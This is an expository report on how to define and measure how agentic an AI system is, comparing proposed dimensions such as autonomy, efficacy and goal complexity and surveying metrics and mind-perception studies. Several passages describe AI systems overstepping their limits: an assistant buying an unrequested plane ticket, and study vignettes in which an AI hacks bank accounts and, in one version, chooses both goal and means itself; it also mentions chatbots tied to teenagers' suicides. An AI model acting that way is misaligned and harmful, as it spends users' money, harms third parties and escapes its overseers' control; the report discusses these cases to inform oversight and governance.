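# Measuring How Agentic an AI System Is

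## What an agent is, and why degrees replaced a yes-or-no answer

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer system that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Researchers have never agreed on a much more precise definition. Since 2023, many people who work on language models have switched from asking whether a system is an agent to asking how agentic it is. This property is called agenticness.

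Degrees replaced a yes-or-no answer for practical reasons. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use "agent" for systems that call on a tool, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that change their behaviour over time, although each needs a different kind of test. Large developers also differ in emphasis. OpenAI emphasises delegation, describing agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises control, describing systems in which the language model directs its own processes and tool use. A fixed script that consults a model at every stage could book a holiday on someone's behalf without the model controlling anything, so it would arguably meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

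### The parts of a system

Suppose someone asks an AI system to plan four days in Lisbon for under 900 euros and book everything. A bare language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write an itinerary, possibly a good one. But it cannot look up tonight's fares or change anything outside the conversation, so the person still has to do the booking.

The same model can be placed inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The bare model could only describe a flight search, but with a scaffold it can make a tool call, which is a request to run a program, in this case a search for flights on certain dates. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model produces the next call. If the cheap fare is gone, the model searches again with other dates. Eventually it calls a payment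 tool and buys the traveller's ticket. The system's environment is everything outside it that it can sense or alter, which here means the airline's site, the hotel's reservations, and the user's inbox and bank account.

The model is identical in both cases, so fully describing how agentic it is requires naming the scaffold. The scaffold can affect results enough to make comparisons unreliable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on nine sets of test tasks, reports that the choice of scaffold drastically changed cost and accuracy. It also includes two agents that differed ninefold in cost and by two percentage points in accuracy.

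The travel example is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) opened *Intelligent agents*, their survey of the field, with an imagined assistant. When it learns that a conference has accepted its owner's paper, it looks into travel arrangements without being asked and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. Wooldridge and Jennings were careful not to claim that such software would exist soon.

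### The classic definitions and the thermostat

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do, and it has two ordinary senses: one who acts, and one who acts in another's place with permission. Lawyers and economists mostly use the second sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from that sense, describing people who delegate work because they lack the skill or because delegation is more efficient. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, as *the word agent is ambiguous* recalls, used "agentic" in his analysis of obedience experiments for people who see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, which is close to the opposite of self-directed. Both senses of "agent" apply in the Lisbon example, where the user sets the goal and the system works out the means.

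Computer scientists were using the word "agent" by 1973, and by the mid-1990s they had many definitions of it. The broadest of the well-known ones comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the leading AI textbook. For them, an agent is whatever people can regard as sensing its surroundings and changing them through effectors, meaning hands, motors or, for software, output. Almost anything meets this definition, including two of their own examples: a clock, which they call a "degenerate" agent because it perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output.

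The stock example is the thermostat, which Wooldridge works through in *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter. A thermostat senses room temperature and produces one of two signals, "too cold" or "OK". Two rules link these signals to its two actions, turning the heating on and turning it off. Its environment is even uncertain, because the room may stay cold with the heating on if the door is open. A thermostat therefore technically meets the definition of an agent. But a definition that groups a thermostat with a program that has access to a bank account is of little help to someone deciding how closely to watch either.

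One response is to add conditions. Franklin and Graesser required that an agent be part of its environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its later input. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might pass. The thermostat and a bacterium both pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, having said in advance that their definition would fail in borderline cases.

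Wooldridge counted a thermostat as an agent, but not an intelligent one, because an intelligent agent responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative in pursuit of its goals and interacts with others. The hard part, in his view, is getting a system to stick to a plan long enough to finish it but drop it once it has become pointless. Wooldridge and Jennings had earlier used a similar list, plus freedom from direct human intervention, to define the *weak* notion of agency. On their *stronger* notion, researchers also describe or build the system in terms normally used for people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

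Stricter definitions can exclude the thermostat, but their proponents disagree about which requirements to add. One definition that Franklin and Graesser collected required purposeful action in the real world, which rules out all software. Another required dialogue and negotiation, which rules out almost every ordinary program. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition was based on the examples its proponent had in mind. This seems right, and it explains why more definitions did not bring people closer to agreement.

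Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that it more or less has. She cites two papers from the same AI conference that both have the word in their titles. One describes a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other describes players trained by trial and error in games such as hide and seek.

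### How degree entered the work on language models

Early definitions of agency already allowed for degrees. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent a "tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They also wrote that a system is autonomous "to the extent that" its own experience determines its behaviour. Bent credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first spectrum, but they distinguished only a weak and a strong notion of agency, and Russell and Norvig's phrase has at least as good a claim to being first.

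For systems based on machine learning, the shift from a yes-or-no answer to degrees came with *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). The paper avoids a binary definition of agency because the disciplines that study it use the word so differently that discussions end in confusion. It names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. In its example of a literature review, a search engine user types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the results. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. We can tell which system is more agentic at this task without deciding whether either is an agent.

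Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and to anticipate the harms that follow when developers lack full control. They also distinguished agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they act only within the factory and affect only the intended product, so on this account they are autonomous but don't have agency.

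The term "agenticness" and its most quoted definition come from OpenAI. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (December 2023), defines a system's agenticness as how far it "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and calls it "a property rather than a category". The paper describes OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as very different from the popular image of an agent, which is something like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it sees no clear line between the two at which agents begin. It also observes that developers were already increasing their systems' agenticness by adding tools to the scaffold. A tool for running code helps a system work alone, and a web browser helps it adapt.

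Under that definition, a system has to *achieve* its goals, so one that pursues them persistently but fails scores low. This ties agenticness rather tightly to competence, even though Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from task performance. Two years later, Bent presents "agenticness" as a new term of her own and defines it as the degree to which a system shows the characteristics people commonly associate with agents. Her definition avoids the tie to success but depends on whatever people happen to associate with agents.

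There was also a social argument for the adjective "agentic". *welcoming diverse approaches keeps machine learning strong*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how statistics departments decided about twenty years earlier that machine learning was not really statistics. Much of the field then developed in computer science departments. Calling systems agentic to different degrees spares researchers a similar dispute over who is working on real agents.

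By mid-2024, many researchers saw agency as a spectrum, according to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes the same view and offers no new definition, but it groups the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic. Some factors concern what the system does, such as pursuing a complex goal without instructions on how to reach it. Others concern its design, such as whether it uses tools or whether a language model decides the order of steps. Anyone measuring agency has to distinguish the two kinds, because a system can have many tools and accomplish very little with them.

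### Several parts, and a matter of degree

People often describe agenticness as a multidimensional continuum, and this runs two claims together.

To call agenticness *multidimensional* is to claim that systems differ in several separate respects. The 1995 travel assistant starts work without a request but stops at a list of options, while the Lisbon booker waits for a request and then spends the money. Each is more agentic in one respect, so neither can be called more agentic overall until somebody decides how much each respect counts.

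Calling agenticness *continuous* means that between any two levels there could be a system in the middle. A property can be continuous even if it has only one dimension. The number of minutes a system works before it needs help, for example, can take any value. A property can also have many dimensions without being continuous. Franklin and Graesser listed nine properties, including learning, mobility and communication, and classed agents by which of them they had, so their scheme has nine dimensions with two positions each. Bent uses both a threshold and degrees. A system must meet three minimum requirements to count as an agent, and only then does she place it on five graded dimensions.

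Examples like the travel assistants are enough to show that agenticness has several dimensions, but the evidence that it is continuous is weaker. Shavit and colleagues mainly point to the absence of a clear line between agents and other systems. People may also fail to find a line because they have not agreed on what they are looking for. Everything Shavit and colleagues report is compatible with a sharp jump somewhere, such as when a model first gets tools.

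Most published scales consist of ordered steps rather than a continuous quantity. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted their levels of autonomy from the six levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. Bent has three levels, called threshold, intermediate and advanced. Such steps rank systems but do not measure how far apart they are. A system at level 4 is more autonomous than one at level 2, but that does not make it twice as autonomous. The gap between levels 1 and 2 also need not equal the gap between 3 and 4, so an average of levels has no clear meaning.

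### Who needs the measurement, and what it involves

Evaluators need a definition of an agent to know what they are testing, and researchers need one to know whether two results concern the same sort of thing. Kapoor and colleagues add that model developers want to know which change in training or design improved the results, while firms choosing a product want to know what they will get for their money. Those firms therefore need the cost in dollars, which a scientist may reasonably leave out.

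Companies that deploy these systems must decide how much to let them do alone. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The deployer could have prevented this by requiring approval before any purchase, but requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of an assistant. Users can also be unsure how much a system will do alone. Lassiter and Bent cite interviews and trials by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the system would go with it.

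Regulators may have the most to lose from a crude measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators risk applying the same standards to a program that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently, which would burden the harmless system or leave the dangerous one without enough oversight. The vocabulary is already reaching policy. Bent notes that an advocacy group adopted OpenAI's definition, calling it "agenticity", and that public policy writers then cited the group.

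Anyone measuring how agentic a system is must first choose the respects in which systems differ and exclude traits that people easily mistake for agency, such as consciousness or a human-like manner. They have to establish that pursuit of a goal explains the system's behaviour at all. Then they can measure the difficulty and length of the goals it can achieve, how little human direction it needs, how much it changes its environment, and how well it handles events that nobody prepared it for. A better model may do better at everything, so they also have to check whether these scores measure anything beyond general capability. After that, they must decide whether to combine the scores or keep them separate, and where, if anywhere, to draw the line between chatbots and agents.

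## Choosing the dimensions

Between 2023 and September 2026, researchers published at least eight lists of the ways in which AI systems can be more or less agentic. The lists overlap a good deal, but no two are the same, and several use the same word for different things or different words for the same thing.

Most of the lists come from people trying to define or govern AI agents. Dung takes a philosophical approach in *Understanding Artificial Agency* and seeks an account that covers both animals and machines. The two newest lists have practical aims. Safin and Balta (2026) wrote *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* for public offices and other organisations that work under strict legal rules. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the evidence on systems that act through software, in simulated worlds and through robots, and ask how much authority that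 evidence justifies giving them.

| Proposal | Goals and plans | Independence from people | Environment | Coping and learning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Goal-directedness; long-term planning | Underspecification | Directness of impact | | |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Goal complexity | Independent execution | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Complex goals | Little supervision; instructions in ordinary language | Complex environment, including unexpected changes | | System design |
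| Dung, 2024 | Goal-directedness; planning | Autonomy | Efficacy | | Acting for reasons |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Efficacy | | Generality |
| Bent, 2025 | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation | Temporal coherence |
| Safin and Balta, 2026 | | Autonomy | Agency | | |
| Zhu and Cai, 2026 | | Delegated authority | Environmental coupling | | Temporal persistence |

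### What the lists share

Every list includes the environment and some form of independence from people. Six of the eight also include goals. The exceptions are the lists by Safin and Balta and by Zhu and Cai, who care more about what a system may do than about how hard its goals are.

The papers agree less closely than they appear to in the table, for example on independence. Chan and colleagues' "underspecification" is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. For Shavit and colleagues, independent execution is how reliably a system reaches its goals with little human intervention, as when a car drives itself in certain conditions. Dung starts with who initiates the activity. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT does nothing until someone types a prompt, so on his account both lack even minimal autonomy, while a cat or a computer-controlled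 character in a video game has it. An assistant that waits for a request and then books a whole holiday unaided would score high on independent execution but lack minimal autonomy by Dung's definition.

Goal-directedness and goal complexity are also different quantities. A thermostat, for example, is highly goal-directed but has a very simple goal. Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if ascribing a goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chess program qualifies because it is useful to expect it to go after the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Shavit and colleagues define goal complexity as how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve, possibly at a required speed or level of reliability.

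The environment column mixes at least three things. Shavit and colleagues ask how complicated the surroundings are, including how many domains, interested parties and tools they involve and over how long. Bent asks how sophisticated the system's perception and actions are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask how much the system can change and how much the environment it acts in matters to people. A system can rate high on one of these and low on another. A program that plays an intricate strategy game faces complicated surroundings but changes nothing outside the game. A program that opens a dam's gates at a fixed water level could flood a valley, even though its surroundings are simple.

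Researchers also disagree about whether physical action should count. Shavit and colleagues deny that agenticness depends on having a body and consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. Dung rates a video-game system low on efficacy because its world is virtual, and reserves high efficacy for systems that act directly on the physical world. That shortcut was reasonable when software agents could do little, but it no longer works well. Zhu and Cai point out that one short software request may affect a live bank or hospital, while a vast generated landscape may run inside a simulator that anyone can reset.

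Some of the apparent consensus comes from generous reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their four dimensions from seven definitions of an agent and report that autonomy, efficacy and goals appear in all seven. But Russell and Norvig's definition includes only sensing an environment and acting on it, and doesn't mention autonomy or goals. For another definition, which describes simulated characters going about their day, they cite the same words about planning the next day as evidence of both efficacy and goal complexity. Their dimensions may still be good, but the survey of definitions is weak support for them.

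### Where the lists conflict

Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a separate dimension, and they concede that not every definition they surveyed mentions it. The others tend to score it as part of another dimension. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from generality, yet their example of greater goal complexity is a system that answers questions about both programming and law, and their example of greater environmental complexity is a program that plays any board game, not just chess. Kapoor and colleagues include the range of tasks and domains in what makes an environment complex. On Bent's scale for goals, a system reaches the middle level by coordinating goals across different domains.

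The lists differ more on learning and memory. Bent treats them as two separate dimensions, learning and adaptation, and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence is the ability to operate consistently over time by keeping and updating a memory of the situation. Dung includes learning in autonomy. He argues that if a designer has built in most of a system's behaviour, the designer still largely controls it, so a highly autonomous system must be able to develop behaviour and goals that nobody deliberately gave it. Cats meet this condition because they pick up new preferences over their lives. Shavit and colleagues require only that a system cope with novel or unexpected circumstances, whether or not it learns anything lasting.

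This affects the ratings of ordinary products. Suppose a travel assistant finds its usual hotel site down, books through another, and retains nothing it could use next time. It has adapted by the coping standard, but has barely begun to by Bent's scale. She rates a typical assistant built on a language model at the lowest level for learning and at the middle level for everything else. She separates learning from autonomy because learning improves future performance, while autonomy keeps the system working when something goes wrong. The distinction is sensible, but it moves much of what Shavit and colleagues call adaptability into autonomy. Her example of middling autonomy is an inspection drone that reroutes around obstacles and changes its procedure when a sensor fails.

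Memory is hard to score as a single dimension. Zhu and Cai include temporal persistence, which ranges from a single response, to tasks that a system can interrupt and resume, to recurring duties. But they warn that the text of a conversation, a memory of past episodes, a saved task record, a learned skill and a lasting permission are not interchangeable. For example, a system might remember every conversation but lose its place in a task whenever the connection drops.

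Only Dung requires acting for reasons, which he calls intentionality. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. The beliefs must combine with one another and with different motives, and change in response to evidence. He thinks these conditions are sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. He also considers a weaker account from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that some systems trained by trial and error act for reasons because they represent what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be. Dung replies that this is only a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, which his list already covers.

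Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the requirement that an agent have mental states like a person's. A robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without beliefs about the room that resemble ours. Which side is right seems to depend on why someone is asking. If they want to know whether a system could deserve moral consideration, whether its reasons are its own may be central. Someone deciding whether to let the system make payments cares about what it will do with the money, whether or not its reasons are its own.

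### Agency and autonomy: two axes, or whole and part

Dung, Bent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one part of being agentic. Safin and Balta instead treat agency and autonomy as independent dimensions, each with five levels. They define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. At level 1, the system works only with supplied text. It gains safe local tools at level 2, the ability to read outside sources at level 3, and the ability to make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, at level 4. At level 5, it can make payments, file final submissions and alter official records.

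Safin and Balta's autonomy levels, adapted from Feng and colleagues, describe the person's role. From least to most autonomy, the person is an operator who commands each sub-task, a collaborator, a consultant whom the system asks about direction, an approver of consequential actions, or an observer. Safin and Balta give examples from opposite corners. One system updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step. Another continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings, but cannot alter any record.

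Safin and Balta add that the axes are coupled in practice. With fewer people checking, fewer errors get corrected, so a highly autonomous system works reliably only if its reach stays within what it can handle alone. They draw this as a set of curves, each connecting equally viable configurations, and state that they assume no formal relationship. The coupling is therefore advice about which systems to deploy, not a finding that the two quantities rise or fall together across existing systems.

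Most of the dispute over axes and parts is about terminology. What Safin and Balta call agency is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, and both pairs would describe the legislation monitor as able to do a lot on its own but change little. The confusion still matters, because a reader who learns that a system has "low agency" could reasonably conclude that someone is supervising it.

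A more serious disagreement is whether autonomy is something a deployer grants or something a system achieves. Safin and Balta report that Feng and colleagues treat it as a deliberate design decision, not a capability. If a company removes every approval step from an incompetent agent, the agent's autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense rises to the highest level, but its independent execution in Shavit and colleagues' sense doesn't change, because it still can't reliably finish the job. Zhu and Cai's "delegated authority" also refers to permission, and they note that people can give a weak model broad credentials. Both quantities are worth knowing, and an evaluator should say which one a score refers to.

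### Four tests for a set of dimensions

Dung proposes six virtues for an account of agency. The account should allow for agents of any origin and any material, so that it does not exclude machines by definition. It should distinguish agency from intelligence and sentience and stay close to established usage. It should also be definite enough to investigate and informative enough to describe how agents differ. But many lists of dimensions could have all six virtues, so someone who has to produce scores needs narrower tests.

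One question in choosing dimensions is whether two systems can differ on a single dimension while matching on all the others. Dung makes the unusually strong claim that once a system has some goal-directedness, it could score high on any combination of the other four dimensions and low on the rest. He considers goal-directedness basic because a robot that chose its movements at random might act unaided and affect the world, but its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, so it would not be an agent.

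The claim mostly holds. The holiday assistant, for example, waits for a request but then changes the world directly. However, two of his definitions overlap. High autonomy requires learning, and so does even minimal planning, because he counts only a *learned* grasp of how one step serves a later one. If a program's designers wrote in every rule, its lack of learning would rule out both high autonomy and any credit for planning, however far ahead it looked.

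Bent gives a robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant the same level for temporal coherence, learning and autonomy, but different levels for environmental interaction and goals. This suggests that a system's goals can become more complex without its autonomy rising. However, she calls the ratings illustrative, and no two of her four rated systems differ on exactly one dimension. She also accepts that the dimensions affect one another. Such dimensions can still be worth rating separately, just as doctors record both height and weight even though taller people tend to weigh more.

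An evaluator must also be able to observe each dimension. Dung thinks autonomy and efficacy usually show in behaviour, since one can watch how much help a system needs to start and to have an effect. Planning may show in a system's design as well as its behaviour. For example, knowing that the Go program AlphaGo simulates possible continuations before it moves is enough to credit it with some planning. To assess whether a system acts for reasons, he suggests testing whether it can evaluate its own thinking, examining its explicit verbal reasoning, and tracking its internal representations. This is the weakest of his proposals, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human self-justification, so a fluent reason is poor evidence that the reason produced the act.

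Even when behaviour is easy to observe, it depends on the whole configuration being evaluated. Zhu and Cai write this configuration as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness (their word for the scaffold), E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. They observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task or a more consequential environment. None of these changes implies the others. If a score is reported without specifying all four parts of S, readers can't tell which of them changed.

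The most common fault is double counting. Shavit and colleagues count a system's range under both goals and environments, as their examples of law and board games show. Dung defines autonomy as functioning without outside intervention, but he also lowers a system's efficacy when a person supervises it, so supervision lowers its score on both dimensions. The border between autonomy and efficacy is so unclear that Bent matches Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" with independent execution, while Dung bases his efficacy dimension on it.

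Zhu and Cai have a similar problem with reversibility. The middle of their authority scale is reversible action under approval, and the top of their environment scale is effects that are difficult to reverse. This makes it unclear where to put an irreversible payment that a person has approved. Safin and Balta handle this better by treating the need for approval as part of autonomy and reversibility as a property of the action itself.

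Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their design factors, such as tool use and planning routines, as a scale. A scale built from these factors would count a system's tools twice, once for having them and again for whatever they let it achieve. It could also give higher scores to elaborate designs that add no accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate designs, which debugged or reflected on their own work, with a very simple program on 164 programming problems. The simple program called a model again, with slightly more randomness, when its code failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate design, and one of the elaborate designs cost over 50 times as much as the simple program.

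Finally, the set of dimensions has to suit its purpose. Zhu and Cai's three dimensions don't measure competence, so a very good system and a very bad one would get the same rating if they had the same permissions, persistence and surroundings. This would be useless to a developer comparing models. The omission makes more sense for an institution deciding how much checking a deployment needs, because Zhu and Cai treat competence as part of the evidence needed to justify the system's authority. Dung's list suits comparisons across species. It implies that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has diminished agency on the efficacy dimension but scores high on all the others. That distinction makes sense in comparative psychology but doesn't help anyone choose booking software.

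### Which dimensions have measures

Lassiter and Bent collected metrics and benchmarks for Bent's five dimensions. Coverage is very uneven, with plenty for environmental interaction. A common navigation metric scores each successful attempt as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the system travelled, scores each failure as zero, and averages the results. A robot that walks 20 metres to a sofa 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt. An index for tool use awards 1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If a system has ten opportunities and makes the best use of a tool in seven, misuses one and ignores a better tool in two, it scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10, or 0.5. Other metrics measure whether repeated runs agree, and how much accuracy the system keeps when a tool fails or someone rewords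 the instructions.

The list of metrics for learning and adaptation is equally long, but many of them measure delay, the cost of the text a model processes, or whether a system's confidence matches its success rate. These are useful to know about a product, but a system could do well on all of them without learning anything. The metric that seems closest to learning is the "adaptability delta", the gain in performance when a system sees a few examples first, but Lassiter and Bent list it under goal-directed behaviour.

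For autonomy, they found four scales of levels, which variously grade the tasks a system does alone, its role, the user's role, and who decides on an action. These scales mostly sort designs into classes. The human intervention rate, which records how often a supervisor has to step in, measures autonomy more directly. The other safety metrics that Lassiter and Bent list alongside it, such as the rate of policy violations, measure how well a system behaves rather than how independently it acts.

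Measures of goal-directed behaviour include Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's graded levels, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4, and simple metrics such as the percentage of tasks completed. A completion rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were.

Temporal coherence has the poorest metrics of the dimensions. They all come from one 2026 source, McCants, who represents a system's internal state as a list of numbers and tracks how far it drifts from a reference state. Few people outside the developer could obtain those numbers. One of the formulas is also puzzling as Lassiter and Bent reproduce it. It averages the distance between the states that follow the same test input at two times, and a low value is supposed to indicate instability. Ordinarily, a small distance would mean the system had responded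 the same way both times. Lassiter and Bent recognise the gap in metrics, since they call for benchmarks of memory and awareness of state.

The survey also helps check for double counting. The tool index appears under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. The number of tokens (small chunks of text) and tool calls per completed task appears under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. Generality is listed as a component of learning and adaptation. If the people who maintain the framework cannot keep its measures separate, other evaluators will probably struggle too. A dimension with many metrics is not necessarily important, because researchers may simply have already built test suites for robots and tools.

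### A working set

Five dimensions do reasonably well on the four tests: goal-directedness, goal complexity, autonomy, efficacy and adaptability. Goal-directedness comes first because the others presuppose it, as Dung's random robot illustrates. Goal complexity can cover planning, memory and persistence. A system that completes a three-day job has planned and remembered well enough for that job, and an evaluator can observe this without determining what kind of memory the system has.

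Four of the eight lists name autonomy, and the other four include some form of independence from people under a different term. Autonomy works best as a dimension if it covers only how much people direct the system, approve its actions and intervene, and leaves out learning. Efficacy then covers what an action changes once it goes through and how much the change matters, so requiring approval lowers autonomy but not efficacy. Adaptability has less support in the lists, but leaving it out would hide the difference between a system that can book a trip only under normal conditions and one that can still do so after the airline redesigns its site. Adaptability should not require lasting learning, because today's assistants would then score near the bottom however well they coped with changes.

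Small changes to the holiday assistant show that most of these dimensions can vary independently. If the user has to approve each payment, autonomy falls. If the developer connects the assistant to a dummy bank account, efficacy falls, though the task is as hard as before. A weaker model might be able to book a single flight but not plan a four-day trip, which is a difference in goal complexity.

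The boundary between goal-directedness and adaptability is the weakest, because persisting through disturbances is evidence of both. One way to separate them is to ask whether anyone prepared the system for the disturbance. A thermostat compensates for an open door, which its designers expected, but does nothing sensible when its sensor breaks.

This report leaves out acting for reasons because it is hard to observe and unnecessary for decisions about supervision. It also leaves out system design because that describes how a system gets its abilities. Generality is harder to place. It could be a sixth dimension, a part of goal complexity, as Shavit and colleagues in effect treat it, or a feature of general capability that a measure of agency should exclude. Choosing among these options requires evidence on how far agency varies independently of general capability.

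## Keeping agency apart from consciousness and human likeness

The five working dimensions leave out traits that people tend to look for in an agent, such as feelings, wishes of its own and a recognisable personality. These traits can still affect a score unintentionally, because people's impressions of a machine mix them with the five dimensions.

### Four things that agenticness is not

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) reserves "sentience" for experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is anything that matters morally for its own sake. A dog is one, because kicking it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. A self-motivated system pursues goals it set itself rather than goals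 someone gave it. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human traits in things that lack them, though writers on AI also use the word for human-like design, such as a name, a face or a warm voice.

Shavit and colleagues state that agenticness is distinct from all four. They mostly picture agentic systems pursuing goals that people define, in surroundings that people choose. In a footnote, they add that agenticness does not require a human-like appearance or manner, though either may make people more likely to see a system as agentic. They do not argue for this distinction, but examples are enough to support it.

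A program that trades shares for a bank could place thousands of orders a day without anyone approving them, and could lose the bank millions in an afternoon. It scores high on autonomy and efficacy, but it has no name, face or conversation, and the bank gave it its goal. A companion chatbot may have a first name and a backstory, and tell the user how much it missed them. If it has no tools, does nothing until the user writes, and keeps no task going from one day to the next, it scores near the bottom on most of the five dimensions, although many people would find it much more like a person than the trading program.

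The chatbot's efficacy is low but not zero, because the user is part of its environment and conversation can affect a person deeply. A low agenticness score therefore doesn't mean a system is safe. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) mentions lawsuits by the families of two American teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots and died by suicide.

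Self-motivation is also distinct from agenticness. The assistant that books four days in Lisbon achieves a complicated goal that its user chose. A program that chooses a new goal for itself each morning, such as counting red cars on a public webcam, could be far less agentic.

Consciousness is harder to separate from agency by example, since nobody can say with confidence whether a given machine is conscious. Dung argues only that the concepts are independent. None of his dimensions of agency presupposes experience, so a being could conceivably score the maximum on all of them and feel nothing, though he leaves open whether the laws of nature permit this. Conversely, philosophers have imagined a conscious subject who passively sees colours without any pleasure or desire, and so has no goals. Dung also keeps ratings of agency independent of consciousness for a practical reason, so that disputes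 about consciousness do not become disputes about agency.

The two assessments also produce different kinds of number. An autonomy rating of 2 out of 5 describes how much autonomy a system has, while a consciousness estimate gives the probability that the system is conscious. For example, suppose there is a 30 to 50 percent chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 30 to 50 percent chance that a certain system is conscious if they are. Long and colleagues calculate that the chance that the system is conscious by this route is then 9 to 25 percent.

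### How people attribute minds

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people decide what has a mind. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had website visitors compare 13 characters, including a man, a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents went through all 78 possible pairs and marked on a five-point scale which character had more of one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The surveys covered 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

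Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they called "experience", contains 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The second, "agency", contains self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having a great deal of agency but little experience. Judgements about which characters deserved punishment for causing a death correlated mainly with agency (0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

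*Dimensions of Mind Perception* reports that experience explained 88 percent of the variation and agency 8 percent, which makes agency look minor. Those figures seem to describe the factors before rotation, a standard adjustment that aligns each capacity with one factor as far as possible. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), lists how strongly each capacity is associated with each factor after rotation, and those values imply that each factor explains about 48 percent of the variation.

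In the same list, consciousness correlates almost equally with experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), so the two factors overlap. Respondents tended to credit characters they saw as good at planning and self-control with awareness too, and evaluators of AI systems need to avoid mixing these judgments. Of the seven "agency" capacities, only planning, described in the survey as making plans and working toward a goal, has a clear counterpart among the five working dimensions.

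The study is also a weak basis for claims about machines. Its factors rest on average ratings of just 13 characters, and the only machine among them was described as a "sociable" robot that sends back "his own signals". The number of factors is also disputed. According to an abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog, four later studies consistently found three groups, relating to the body, the heart and the mind, and each group mixed experience with agency.

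### What happens when a story gives an AI system more autonomy

Carro and Lagnado tested perceptions of agency more directly, in five studies published in March 2026. Participants recruited online in the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated the AI system and its user from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

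The second study varied who made the decisions. In the low-agency story, the user tells the system to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the medium-agency story, he asks it only to "generate money quickly" and the system chooses hacking. In the high-agency story, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the system chooses both the goal and the means. Each participant read one story. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, but their three groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162.

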